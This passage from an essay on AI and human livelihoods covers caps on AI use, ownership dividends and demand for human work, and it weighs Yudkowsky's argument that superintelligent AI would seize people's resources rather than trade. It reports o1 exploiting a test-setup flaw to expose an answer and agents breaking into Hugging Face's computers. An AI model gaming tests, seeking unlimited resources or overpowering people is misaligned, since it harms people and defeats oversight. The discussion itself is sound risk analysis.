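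A limit on the total amount of AI would protect many jobs by keeping the price of AI work high. The carers discussed earlier could live on their wages if an hour of AI work cost at least $50. If AI costs $2 an hour to run, a legal limit could keep the price at $50, but anyone who secretly ran more would make a profit of $48 an hour. Governments could find large data centres fairly easily because the centres need so much power. It would be much harder to find small models like the one that sorted text on a single consumer graphics card.

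A state that limits AI may also fall behind one that doesn't, as in the story of the two AI-run states. An agreement between states would reduce this problem, but each state would still gain by cheating.

Laws can still protect weaker competitors, because AI companies have offices, bank accounts and data centres that governments can reach. In this respect the companies are unlike a demon that resists every predator. The protection lasts as long as governments can reach them and enough voters or officials want to keep it.

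### Owning the machines

Ownership can protect people's income even if it doesn't protect their jobs. In the example based on Restrepo's model, workers ended up with $100 a day out of a total of $10,000, and the owners of compute received the rest. If the workers had owned 1 percent of the compute, they would have received another $99 a day, almost doubling their income. With 10 percent, they would have received another $990, about ten times their wages.

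But people who live on wages usually own little, and saving up for shares is hard after wages have fallen. Governments could give everyone a stake instead. Alaska does something similar. It invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, whether or not they work.

Alaska's dividend also shows how such an income can shrink. It paid each resident just over $2,000 in 2015. The next year the governor vetoed about half of the money because the state had a large budget deficit, and each resident received about $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Private shares are harder to take away than a public dividend, but their value still depends on courts and companies honouring them.

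### Customers who want a human being

Some customers may prefer a person even when AI does the work better, as chess audiences do. This protection is unusual because improvements in AI cannot directly remove it. Even an AI system that writes better songs than any person cannot offer a song written by a person. The preference is like a nutrient in the tank of microbes that only one species can use, and an AI that could not benefit from it would not quite be a Hutchinsonian demon.

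Psychologists have tested the preference for human-made work by showing people the same pictures or poems with different labels. People generally rate a work lower when they believe AI made it. Without labels, though, they often cannot tell which works people made, and they sometimes prefer the AI's. So they partly value knowing that a person was involved, and sellers can exploit that by lying. The preference protects human artists only if customers can trust the label, which may require a law.

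A stated preference for human work may also be too small to give a worker enough to live on. Suppose AI does a day's bookkeeping for $5 and a client will pay 50 percent more for a human. The bookkeeper gets $7.50, but she needs $40. If the AI's price falls to $1, the same preference adds only 50 cents, and she gets $1.50. To support her, clients would then have to pay at least $39 more than the AI costs, even if it became cheaper still.

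People pay a premium for human work in some cases, such as concerts, and they may also want a person to look after their children. They are less likely to pay it for bookkeeping. Handmade goods can become more prized as they become rarer, which might help their makers in the way that an advantage when rare helps a species recover. But prized goods usually support few makers. The number of people who can live this way is limited to what customers spend on human work divided by the cost of living per person. If most income goes to a small group of owners, that spending will depend largely on their tastes.

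### Taking instead of trading

Laws, property and trade all depend on the stronger side following the rules. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent AI would have no reason to follow them unless it cared about people.

In his example, the imaginary country Freedonia is better than its neighbour Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns. Both still gain from trade, as Ricardo's principle predicts. Trade reduces the labor Freedonia needs from 26 hours to 25, and the labor Sylvania needs from 50 hours to 45.

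But the principle compares trade only with leaving each other alone, and Freedonia could also seize Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If using the land would save it three hours, and seizing the land took less than two, Freedonia would gain more by seizing the land than by trading. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could often gain more from the land than from trade with the people who lived on it. People sent horses to glue factories for a similar reason, once the horses' work was worth less than the hay they ate.

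AI could gain far more by taking the carers' resources than it gains from their work. Their 500 hours of work save 50 hours of AI time. If a carer's living costs are $5 for each hour she works, keeping the carers alive takes $2,500 worth of food, land and energy. At $2 an hour, resources of that value could run AI for 1,250 hours. This assumes that the resources can be turned into computing at those prices, which would not be true if chips were scarce. But even if only a tenth of them could be converted, they would run AI for 125 hours, so taking them would still be the better option if it required little effort.

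Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system would not lead AI to spare people. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI capturing the Sun's light would lose very little by leaving a gap for the Earth. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would pay. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with the goal of keeping people alive would need little energy to do it. Eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

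The argument therefore depends on whether any AI system would pursue unlimited resources. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep making AI more persistent, because persistent AI solves harder problems and earns more. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was told to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup and used it to start the program in a way that revealed the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that a system would pursue unlimited resources outside its task.

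### Reasons AI might leave people alone

One argument is that powerful creatures with conflicting aims often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People could try to exterminate jellyfish, but it is easier to swim elsewhere. On this view, greater capability would make it easier for an AI to attack people, but also easier to work with them or get what it needs without them, so it is not by itself a reason to expect an attack.

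This reply is right that the ability to destroy somebody is not a motive for doing so. But reducing the resources that every option uses up can still change which one is best. Suppose an AI could take 50 units of resources from people but would use up 100 in the conflict, while avoiding people would use up 10. Taking the resources would leave it 50 units worse off and avoiding people only 10, so it avoids them. If both options used up a tenth as much, taking the resources would leave the AI 40 units better off, while avoiding people would leave it 1 unit worse off.

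The examples from nature also include many pairs of species that need different resources. People ignore plankton because people don't need the space plankton live in. They have harmed rainforest animals much more, often without hostility, because they wanted the land. The rainforest is the more worrying comparison for AI that needs land and energy.

In the philosophical paper *The selfish machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that AI need not develop the drive to dominate that evolution has given many animals, because developers can select for docility as animal breeders do.

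Hendrycks expects competition between companies to undermine this. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators demanded it. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works.

This is a strong answer to the claim that selection must make AI selfish, but not to Yudkowsky's argument, which does not assume an evolved drive. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them just to do its job. Boudry and Friederich mention this possibility but leave it outside the scope of their paper. People had trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 and set them to work, so those agents had not evolved without supervision either.

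Docile AI does not protect people from its owners either. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and that an army could select AI for its ability to kill while keeping full control of it. Owners have so far had to respect other people's rights partly because they needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If obedient AI could fill all those roles, laws and dividends would protect other people only if someone besides the owners could still enforce them.
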